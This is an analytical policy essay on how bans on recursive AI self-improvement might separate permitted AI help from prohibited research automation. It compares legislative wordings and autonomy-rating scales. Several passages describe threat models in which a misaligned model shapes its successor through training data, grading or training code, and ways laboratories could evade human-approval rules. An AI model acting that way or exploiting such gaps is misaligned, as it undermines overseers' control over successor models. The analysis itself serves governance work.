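# Degree of Autonomy and Loop Closure as Tests for Prohibited AI Research Automation

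## How AI models are developed and what it means for the loop to close

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI models more capable or safer, from choosing questions to training and evaluating the next model. Leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now use their existing models to do a large part of this work. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same work better. Several proposals would ban recursive self-improvement in whole or in part, and a ban needs a test that separates permitted help from prohibited automation. Two tests are obvious candidates. Under the experiment-choice test, research becomes prohibited when humans stop choosing the experiments. Under the training-input test, it becomes prohibited when AI outputs enter the training of a successor model without human selection.

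Anthropic uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in both a narrow and a wide sense. *When AI builds itself*, published by the company, reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, using it for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he says "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic". A law that banned recursive self-improvement without defining it could therefore be read as prohibiting nothing that exists today or as prohibiting the daily work of the leading laboratories.

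The wide sense is closer to how the process runs, since no single AI has to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the process as one in which gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next, and says that a rising share of AI labour does not by itself show that this is happening. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the process as a property of the whole research system, including the human researchers, computers and evaluation procedures. It can also begin before research is fully automated. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, include AI that curates or creates better training data for the next generation of models, and they think it plausible that this is already happening.

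### One development cycle

A current AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and training adjusts them to improve the model's outputs. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, which developers can test, go back to or train further.

Direction-setting means deciding which research questions to pursue and which experiments to run. A laboratory that wants its next model to be better at finding bugs in large programs, for example, has to decide whether to experiment with harder practice problems or look for the trouble elsewhere. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set the priorities for the company's own research and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AI can help with these decisions too. *Measuring AI R&D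 Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

The team then designs an experiment. They might take a small model, train one copy on the old practice problems and another on the harder ones, and choose in advance which score they will use to compare them. Next, they write the code, collect the data and run the experiment. Some runs need no attention once started, but a large run involves spreading the work over many machines, watching for signs of failure and intervening when needed. The team then interprets the results, which is easy to get wrong. If the second copy scores four points higher, it may have learned to find bugs, or it may have learned to pass the tests without finding any.

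*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two kinds of staff who share these steps at the big companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, make sense of unexpected results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write code, monitor runs, fix bugs and build datasets. At the time of the workshop, AI had helped most with the engineering. A research agent, an AI system that plans, runs and interprets experiments over many steps without instructions for each step, does both kinds of work.

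The laboratory must then decide what enters the next model. OpenAI describes the goal as getting an improvement into one of its core models, so an experiment that ends in an internal memo has not yet changed a model. In the bug-finding example, the laboratory could include the practice problems, the program that grades the answers, or a change to the recipe, which is the code and settings of the training run. An AI system may have produced any of these.

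Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, from which it picks up general knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then prepares the resulting base model for use. It includes training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The score each attempt receives, called the reward signal, can come from human raters, an automatic check such as running the model's code against tests, or another AI model acting as judge.

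AI output can also serve directly as training data. Developers increasingly use synthetic data, which algorithms generate to stand in for real-world data. In distillation, they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. Because a small amount of AI output can change a model substantially, a rule that measures AI's contribution by volume may understate it.

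Developers alternate post-training with evaluation until the model meets its specification. Staff then start using it, often before the public hears of it. Weight promotion means putting newly trained weights to use, for example to run the laboratory's research agents. As soon as the new model runs those agents, it begins work on its successor. The laboratory may release the model to customers later, or not at all. Bodkin and colleagues observe that governance requirements tied to public deployment therefore do not cover the risks of automated research.

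In practice, AI development is less orderly than this sequence. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which proposes a catalogue of research tasks modelled on a standard database of American occupations, lists more than sixty tasks and warns that "pretraining plus post-training" badly oversimplifies the process. Developers also keep fine-tuning models after deployment, so the next model may arrive as a series of small updates. A rule that refers to a successor model therefore has to define when one begins.

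### Autonomy and loop closure

Autonomy is how much AI decides within a step. Loop closure is the degree to which an AI system's outputs reach the training of its successor without a human decision in between. The two often rise together, but either can be high while the other is low.

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 combined high autonomy with low closure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem in safety research: how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. A method's score is the share it recovers of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered roughly 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. People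 had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. The loop stayed open, however, because the agents produced only a research finding, and someone would have had to decide to use any of it to train a later Claude. Anthropic also acknowledges that the finding did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Data filtering is the opposite case. Toner and colleagues report that laboratories use language models as judges "at massive scale", including to filter training data. The judge's task is narrow. A person writes an instruction, such as to keep a page if its explanation is clear and correct, and the model returns "keep" or "drop" for each page. It does not choose research questions or design experiments. But its decisions determine what the successor model learns from, and there are too many for any team of people to read. If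 the judge systematically favours text that resembles its own, the successor trains on more of that text.

A person wrote the data filter's instruction and chose to use it, which is why closure comes in degrees. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and grades the systems in them by who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, the signal for improvement is automatic, and people audit outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. Nearly all the surveyed work belongs to the middle grade. So does the data filter, as long as people check samples of its verdicts and approve the finished model. The less they check, the closer the filter comes to a closed loop, even if its software stays the same.

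The middle grade covers a wide range of systems. In *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, software reviews past work, attributes errors to causes and trains the model automatically. Only promotion to production waits for evaluation and deployment gates. An inspector who looked at the training inputs would find little human selection, while one who looked at weight promotion would find a point where the process stops.

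"Closure" has other meanings in the literature that drafters should know if they use the word. Burtsev defines operational closure as the fraction, from 0 to 1, of a potential gain in research productivity that survives the development pipeline. He stresses that it is a property of the development process and not simply a matter of model autonomy. A highly autonomous workflow scores low if its outputs keep failing evaluation, while a laboratory full of quick, competent human reviewers can score high.

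*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a paper on the limits of self-training, uses "closed" differently. It calls a loop "epistemically closed" to the extent that its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from one model family, with no independent signal of correctness. If a system invents theorems, attempts proofs and trains on whatever a proof checker accepts, its loop is epistemically open because the checker can reject a bad proof however confident the model is. A rule about human selection would treat the same loop as closed if no person ever looks at it.

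### Two reasons for a ban

People who want to restrict automated AI research have two different worries, and the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe affirmed versions of both.

One risk is that if better models speed up research and the research yields better models, capabilities could grow faster than companies, legislatures or the public can notice and react. Chan and colleagues point out that understanding a new technology's effects and working out a response already takes years, and that this time may not shrink when research speeds up. The gap between the systems inside companies and those outsiders can examine may also widen. The size of the acceleration is disputed. Shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could both dampen it, and the workshop's participants were divided between those who expected rapid progress towards very advanced systems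 and those who expected an early plateau.

The other worry is that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, may pass its faults to the next model. It could do so by accident or by design if it writes training data, grades attempts or edits the training code. Anthropic describes a future in which the rare misalignment of present models compounds as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Bodkin and colleagues describe a version that requires no bad intent, in which ordinary flaws in AI-made research pass into trained models, where they may be undetectable and removing them means retraining.

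Automation could also ease this second worry. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents leave logs and intermediate outputs, which make their work easier to audit than a human researcher's, and that handing routine work to AI frees people for oversight. They add that people may instead spend the freed time making models more capable, and under competitive pressure that seems to me the more likely outcome.

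A test can limit the pace of research without stopping a misaligned AI from shaping its successor, or the reverse. In one hypothetical laboratory, people choose every experiment, but AI judges filter all the training data and AI models write all the practice problems. This laboratory passes the experiment-choice test. Human deliberation may limit its pace, but a misaligned judge could freely shape the successor. In a second laboratory, agents choose and run ten thousand experiments a week, and one finds a way to train a model with half the computing power. People check the method, adopt it, and pick every document and practice problem by hand. This laboratory passes the training-input test even if methods count as inputs, because people selected this one, but its research still moves at the speed of the agents. A researcher in a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite said that the more concrete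 a red line becomes, the less closely it tracks the intelligence explosion that was the reason for drawing it.

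## What proposed bans require of humans

Most proposals to ban self-improving AI forbid it only when humans are not involved. Depending on the proposal, an AI system must not improve itself without human approval, without human input, or on its own. These similar phrases require different things of a laboratory's staff.

Suppose a laboratory's AI research agents notice that its model handles long documents badly. They design a new training recipe, test it on small models and write a two-page summary. A research manager reads the summary and approves the recipe for the next model. The laboratory fails the experiment-choice test because the manager chose none of the experiments. It passes the training-input test if reading a summary and agreeing with it counts as selection. Some of the proposals would therefore prohibit this arrangement, and others would allow it.

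### Approval and assistance

In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, produced an influential statement in Beijing that no AI system should "be able to" replicate or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) put this wording to some of the researchers they interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The statement also covers the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to successor models.

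Approval is a decision that a person can make in seconds, while assistance requires work. The manager in the example approved the recipe but did not help make it. Technicians who replace failed chips during an unauthorised training run provide assistance but not approval. The statement joins the two conditions with "and", so on a strict reading the example laboratory is in breach.

A laboratory's lawyer would reply that people did assist, since they built the computing cluster, wrote the agents' standing instructions and restarted a crashed run. The statement does not specify how much help is enough. If any help counts, the requirement adds almost nothing, because every training run depends on somebody keeping the machines on. If people must contribute something the AI could not have done alone, the range of permitted research shrinks as AI improves, until a laboratory has to keep people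 in jobs that its agents could do. Some supporters of a ban would welcome that. A requirement for real assistance ties the process to the speed of human work, in addition to giving people the veto they would have under a requirement for approval.

The second condition, assistance, is easy to omit. Field and colleagues give the full phrase in their list of interview questions, but their introduction states the rule as "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". The example laboratory complies with this version because it doesn't require assistance. The shorter version also omits "be able to". With those words, a laboratory breaks the rule as soon as its agents hold credentials that would let them start a training run unasked, rather than only when an agent uses those credentials. The longer version is more useful for prevention because an inspector can check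 credentials before anything has gone wrong.

Neither version specifies what a person has to approve, or how often. A manager could sign a form in January that covers every improvement the agents make until June. Because the approval is for the improvement and not for the experiments behind it, the wording is closer to the training-input test. Assistance could mean choosing the experiments, but it could also mean labelling data.

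The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. The call doesn't specify the limits, but its organisers suggest examples, including a prohibition on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. This wording again omits the requirement for human assistance, so the manager's signature would satisfy it. A developer could also exploit the word "significantly" by releasing a successor as a long series of small updates. Like the Dialogues statement, the call has no legal force.

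### The bills in Congress

*'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the Human Control Over AI Act planned by Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, based on a summary he gave to CNBC. The bill would outlaw models that improve themselves recursively or that alter their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls "on their own" until federal safeguards are in place and a new federal agency has approved the activity. The agency would also license the training of models, which would give it a chance to examine what goes into them.

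If the example laboratory's work counts as recursive self-improvement, its manager's approval would be no defence under this bill. It is hard to tell whether the work counts. Anthropic's narrow sense requires full autonomy, so the manager's decision might be enough to take the laboratory outside the ban, while the wide sense would extend the ban to most of the industry. The placing of "on their own" adds to the doubt, because in Stan's account it comes after the list of controls. If the phrase also applies to self-improvement, one human decision might again be enough, and the rule would resemble a weak form of the training-input test. If it does not, the bill implies neither test. The part about objectives and shutdown controls is easier to apply, since an inspector can look for edits to particular files and ask who made them.

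Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead ban a level of capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines artificial superintelligence as a system whose abilities match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody could develop or deploy such a system, and individuals who tried would face up to 20 years in prison. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had rules in place.

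The summary contains nothing about self-improvement or who directs research, so it implies neither test. A superintelligent model would be illegal even if people had designed every part of it by hand. The example laboratory would have to stop during the pause like everyone else, and afterward the agency would judge it by what its model could do.

According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), another provision of the bill bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to modify their own functions. Drafters would need to decide whether a model that writes the training recipe for its successor is modifying its own functions, since the successor has different weights. Counting this as self-modification would extend the ban to any model that can competently edit training code, while excluding it would leave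 out the main way AI now contributes to better AI.

Roll Call also reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. The approval requirement would not cover a model that a company uses only internally to run its research agents. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view on this, half expected companies to keep models of that kind to themselves. Sanders and Casar say the agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, but monitoring alone does not require companies to wait for a decision.

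Both bills were at a very early stage in the autumn of 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) called the first bill "forthcoming" on 3 September. The sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, but it did not yet have the number a bill receives on formal introduction. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass. As of 29 September, Khanna was still planning to introduce his bill. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again.

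*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, proposes that Congress first form a committee of both chambers to address the danger of automated AI research. The Center considers this danger serious and urgent enough for decisive action. The committee could work out what a ban should require of people, but the proposal does not set out requirements that a laboratory could follow today.

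### California

In November 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes this as AI that can design its own successor "without human input". Avoiding the cap under this wording would take less human involvement than under any other wording discussed here. The manager's approval is an input, and so is a one-line instruction to make the next model better at long documents, so a laboratory would be unlikely to fall within the definition.

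Two state senators followed with bills when the legislature opened on 7 December. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would let the state's emergency services office step in when AI is advancing dangerously fast. The office could then restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, or delay the internal deployment of new frontier models. The power to delay deployment would directly hold up weight promotion, which the approval requirement in the Sanders-Casar bill would miss. The bill does not fix a required human role in advance. Its power to restrict automation would instead let officials write either test, or a different one, when they needed it, and the example laboratory could operate freely until then.

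Jerry McNerney's package would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. According to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), it would also set safety standards and require plans for emergency shutdown. Another of McNerney's measures, according to The San Francisco Focal, would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators. Oversight differs from both approval and assistance. An evaluator could watch the agents design the recipe and the manager accept it, but could not stop either unless the law also grants that authority. The manager could not serve as the evaluator because the manager works for the laboratory.

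### What researchers said about red lines

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 AI researchers they invited, in August and September 2025. They found seven through publications on self-improvement or automated research, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and referrals from earlier interviewees. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies and four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five came from other companies and nonprofits.

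Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their reasons are more useful than such counts, which are weak evidence about the field as a whole because people who agree to an hour-long interview about automated research probably worry about it more than those who don't. Field and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was not random, and a single author derived the themes from the transcripts.

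The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if anyone crosses it. Participants split over whether such lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw practical problems. A researcher at a frontier company thought it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. Some said that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Others worried that a line might come too early and block useful work, or come too late to be useful. One frontier researcher expected that developers might reach any near-term threshold and find that it was "not that big of a deal". This concern has some merit, because AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, and a drafter in 2023 could easily have chosen that as the line.

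A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit raised the objection that a concrete line drifts away from the danger. If a law forbids AI to "take over its own development", the phrase captures the worry, but two inspectors could visit the example laboratory and come to opposite conclusions. Suppose the drafter instead requires a named employee to approve every training run above a certain size. The inspectors will now agree, but the agents still design everything, the manager can approve fifty runs in an afternoon, and the laboratory can split a large run into several below the limit. The rule now targets something that usually accompanies the danger, and the penalty gives laboratories a reason to comply without reducing the danger itself. Economists call this general problem Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people have a reason to aim at it.

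### The case for a bright line

A former frontier-company researcher in the same study called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". If the law instead requires "adequate human control", someone has to decide what is adequate. That person will often work for the company, know that competitors are moving ahead, and rely on explanations written by the AI system in question. Checking whether a named employee signed before the run began takes much less judgment and trust. A company or country that stops at a red line will also want to know whether its rivals have stopped, and it can check a signature or a credential more easily than the quality of someone's judgment.

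People who could go to prison for 20 years need to know beforehand which acts are crimes, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for an ordinary person to understand.

Almost all participants supported some form of transparency measure, and five clearly favoured transparency over rigid thresholds. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill promoted by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would track self-improvement without banning it. Better information would help with almost any policy, but somebody still has to decide which findings should lead to action. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* notes that there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development. A government that collects reports without settling this may have to decide in the middle of an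 emergency.

Drift weakens some rules more than others. A speed limit is a crude proxy for dangerous driving, since many people drive badly below it, but nobody can obey it while driving fast. A drafter therefore needs to ask how easily a laboratory could comply while continuing the activity that caused the worry. Requiring only human approval does poorly on this test because approval takes a few minutes of a manager's day. Requiring people to choose the experiments or select the training inputs takes more human work, provided that they really do it.

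A drafter can also write a ban broader than the danger requires and let a regulator license the safe activities it covers, which is roughly Khanna's approach. Giving the ban an end date, as McNerney's temporary pause would, partly answers the complaint that fixed thresholds become outdated. Under licensing, though, the agency would have to decide case by case which automated research to allow, so it would need the distinctions that the broad ban let the drafter avoid.

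## Scales for rating how much of a research process is automated

An agency that licensed automated research would have to describe laboratories that are only partly automated. Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, have built scales for this since the 1970s, and AI researchers have recently added several more. The scales rate different things, so two inspectors using different scales could give the same laboratory very different scores.

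### Consent and veto

The best-known scale comes from a report about underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how an operator and a computer could share control of a remote undersea vehicle and its mechanical arm, for jobs such as finding an object and recovering it. They listed ten ways to divide the work. Later writers mostly use the slightly reworded list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). In paraphrase, it runs:

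| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Sets out all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
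| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

A legal line could fall between levels 5 and 6. If nobody responds, the work waits at level 5, where a person must consent, but goes ahead at level 6, where a person can only veto it.

Suppose a laboratory's research agents propose 200 experiments a week and the research manager has time to consider 30. If the law requires consent, and the manager doesn't approve proposals unread, at most 30 experiments run. If the law requires only a chance to veto, the 170 that nobody looked at also run, because a veto stops only proposals that somebody notices in time. Requiring consent therefore keeps research from moving faster than people can review it, which is what people worried about the pace of AI progress want.

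The length of the veto period also matters. In the 1978 version of the scale, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action. The 2000 version allows only a restricted time, which could be ten minutes at three in the morning. A statute that relied on vetoes would have to set the length of the period and specify when it starts.

Some of the proposed bans fit this scale fairly well. The Beijing statement's "explicit human approval" puts the line between levels 5 and 6, because a manager who fails to object has not given explicit approval. Khanna's "on their own" is harder to place, since a company could argue that a system that waits a day for objections is not acting on its own. McNerney's oversight measure might allow outside evaluators to watch without the power to intervene, which would leave a laboratory at level 7.

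### Four functions instead of one

The ten levels mostly describe who decides and who acts, and largely leave out who gathered the evidence for the decision and who interpreted it. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore proposed rating four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system can have a different level for each.

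In AI research, acquiring information includes collecting examples of a model's mistakes and finding relevant papers. Analysis means looking for patterns in the mistakes and estimating which changes might help. Deciding means setting the research direction by choosing questions and experiments. Acting means writing the code and running the experiment.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. A drafter can instead use it to cap the automation of one function while leaving the others unrestricted. The experiment-choice test caps only the automation of deciding, so a laboratory could fully automate its literature searches, data analysis and coding and still pass.

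An AI judge that filters training data doesn't choose experiments, so someone rating the research project could leave it out. For the training-input test, an inspection form would need a separate line for who decides what enters the successor's training.

### Rating an agent by its user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) rates an AI agent by the role its user plays. It illustrates five levels with the same request, in which a user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT appeared.

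At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and looks for sources while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who edits the agent's draft plan, divides the tasks with the agent, and can take over its share at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*, who gives advice while the agent plans and does the work. The user can ask for changes but may not be able to edit the output directly. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs something like a password or permission for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read the activity logs but whose only control is an emergency off-switch.

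A user's power to veto an agent's actions doesn't fit neatly into this scale. If an agent announces each experiment and waits a day for objections, its user has more power than an observer but doesn't have to make the decisions required of an approver. Level 4 requires approval only for consequential actions, so someone has to define which actions count. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to recognise them reliably. If a laboratory's agents treated only large training runs as consequential, they could choose thousands of small experiments without asking and remain at level 4.

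The definition of "user" is a bigger problem for drafters. Feng and colleagues use the word for whoever makes the original request, including another AI agent. A laboratory could therefore truthfully report level 4 if one model proposed experiments, a second model approved them, and no person read the proposals. A rule that used the scale would have to specify that the user is human.

The scale treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from an agent's capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The rating therefore applies to a particular set-up, and a laboratory could quickly change the rating by editing the agent's permissions.

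Feng and colleagues propose keeping ratings current with autonomy certificates, which would set the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent and evidence of its behavior, and an outside body would run its own tests before issuing a certificate. The later version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, suggests that the issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. A change to the agent's model, tools or working environment would require renewal, although minor updates could get a faster review. A laboratory that changes its research agents' weights every few weeks would therefore need frequent renewals.

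The outside body could rate an agent using what Feng and colleagues call an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, testers repeat the tasks with a user who can approve or reject actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on down the levels. The agent's rating is the level at which it first reaches the chosen success rate.

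The choice of target success rate can greatly change an agent's level. For example, an agent that completes 55% of the tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice is at level 3 if the target is 80%, but at level 5 if the target is 50%. The test also measures how much help an agent needs on a benchmark, while an inspector wants to know how much direction it gets in actual use. People might closely supervise an agent that could work alone, or give no advice to one that needs it.

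### Rating the tasks

Epoch AI's catalogue rates research tasks instead of agents. It divides more than sixty of them among six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each task gets a score from 0 to 5:

| Autonomy level | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Marginal help, such as looking things up or polishing a write-up |
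| 2 | Useful help with parts of the task, while a person does most of the driving and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large pieces of the work under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4 | Most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

For tasks in the Decide category, people make the decisions at level 3, only approve them at level 4, and do neither at level 5. A rule that humans must choose the experiments would therefore set its limit at level 3, and a rule that required only human approval would set it at level 4.

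The catalogue's detail is helpful here. Its compilers, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. They divided tasks especially finely when those tasks depend on research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe. People disagree about how soon AI will acquire such taste, and the experiment-choice test is about the decisions that require it. The standard American database of occupations is far too coarse for this purpose, since one of its tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software.

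The scores are much less useful for enforcement. Denain, Kwon and Ho based them on their own judgment of what current AI does, a method they call quite subjective. Epoch AI published the catalogue in a newsletter where authors give their personal views. The scores describe AI research in general as of June 2026, so an inspector would have to rate each laboratory separately. A laboratory's researchers know best what their agents do, but they also have the most to lose from a high score.

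Epoch AI suggests better sources of evidence, including surveys of researchers and internal benchmarks. A laboratory could also sort its AI usage logs by task, separating requests to write experiment code from requests to decide which experiment to run next. An inspector could then see how often staff asked AI for advice on research direction, but not how often they followed it.

A list of human tasks may also become outdated. Denain, Kwon and Ho note that AI systems with other ways to communicate may not need to write memos for each other, and that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. A rule based on the list would not cover automated work that has no human counterpart.

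### The same system at level 2 and level 4

The numbers on different scales are not interchangeable. *The AI Scientist* is a 2024 system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results as a paper. Deli Chen's *From Copilots to Colleagues* puts it at level 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, because nobody intervenes while it works. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated science, puts it at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, because people still have to check its results before relying on them.

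Both ratings are reasonable. Chen's scale gives higher ratings to systems that can work for a long time without supervision, while *AutoResearch AI* reserves level 3 for systems whose results are credible without routine human checks at each step. But a law that prohibited "level 4 research automation" would ban this system under Chen's scale and allow it under the *AutoResearch AI* scale, where it is only at level 2.

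Chen's levels also combine how much an agent decides with how long it runs alone, although an agent can do a lot of one and little of the other. An agent that spends three days testing 500 settings listed by a researcher would easily pass the experiment-choice test, because it chose none of the experiments. An agent that thinks of a new experiment every ten minutes might fail, even though it asks a person for permission each time.

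### Rating one project

Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to handle long documents better, and an inspector rates the project using Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions and Epoch AI's levels.

| Function | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Agents collect failed conversations and relevant papers unaided | 5 |
| Analysing it | Agents sort the failures into types under a researcher's close direction | 3 |
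| Deciding | The researcher chooses every experiment and uses AI only to tidy the written plan | 1 |
| Acting | Agents write the code and run the experiments from a short request, and the researcher approves the results | 4 |

Suppose the law allows projects rated below 3, requires a licence for those rated at least 3 but below 4, and prohibits those rated 4 or above. If the law uses the project's average rating, which is 13 divided by 4, or 3.25, the project needs a licence. If it uses the maximum rating, which is 5, the project is prohibited. If it uses the rating for deciding, which is 1, the project is allowed without a licence.

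The laboratory then reorganises so that agents choose the experiments and the researcher approves their plan, which raises the rating for deciding to 4. Human engineers write the code and run the experiments themselves, using AI only to look up commands, which lowers the rating for acting to 1. The average is still 3.25 and the maximum is still 5, so only the rating for deciding shows that the researcher no longer chooses the experiments.

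Averages also assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which nothing in the rubric supports. They depend on how many tasks are on the list, too. If five of sixty equally weighted tasks involved setting the research direction, a laboratory could fully automate all five, going from 0 to 5 on each, and its average would rise by only about 0.4. It could cancel out that rise by giving five fully automated routine tasks, such as writing memos, back to its staff.

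A rule based on the maximum rating prevents this dilution, but it covers far too much. It would treat a program that downloads new papers every night like an agent that plans the laboratory's research, because the program performs its task with no human involvement.

The rating for deciding is the best of the three for the experiment-choice test if the law specifies which decisions count. Choosing a question, choosing an experiment, stopping a run early and scaling up a successful method are all decisions, and a laboratory could have people choose the question and leave the rest to agents. The inspector should rate each decision named in the law and use the highest score. This keeps the advantage of using a maximum without banning the program that downloads papers.

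### What levels leave out

Many human-factors researchers object to level scales in general. A single scale suggests that every increase in automation reduces human control, but a laboratory can increase both. Its agents might run ten times as many experiments while its staff get clearer displays, firm spending limits and a way to stop any individual run. A scale also makes the top level look like the goal, an impression that designers of the newer scales have tried to discourage. *AutoResearch AI* describes its levels as ways of allocating control and responsibility, not as a ranking of what is desirable. Feng and colleagues stress that more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent.

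A ban based on these levels would treat higher levels as more dangerous, which can be misleading. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that needs a user's approval to do so. If the approval takes one click, the risks are similar. A legal limit between those levels would treat the two agents very differently unless the law also required the approver to do some real work.

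The other objection is that people and machines depend on each other in ways a division of tasks doesn't capture. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* provides some evidence from an experiment with a simulated control task. Performance was significantly worse when people and software generated options jointly than when either did so alone. When the software selected among the options, operators had less work and a better grasp of the situation, though overall performance improved only slightly.

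These results count against the assumptions that adding a person to a function always helps and that the people who make the decisions will understand the situation best. They may not carry over to AI research, where a person can spend days considering an experiment instead of reacting to a changing display. Still, they suggest that a drafter should be careful about requiring people and agents to choose experiments together, since this could turn out worse than either choosing alone.

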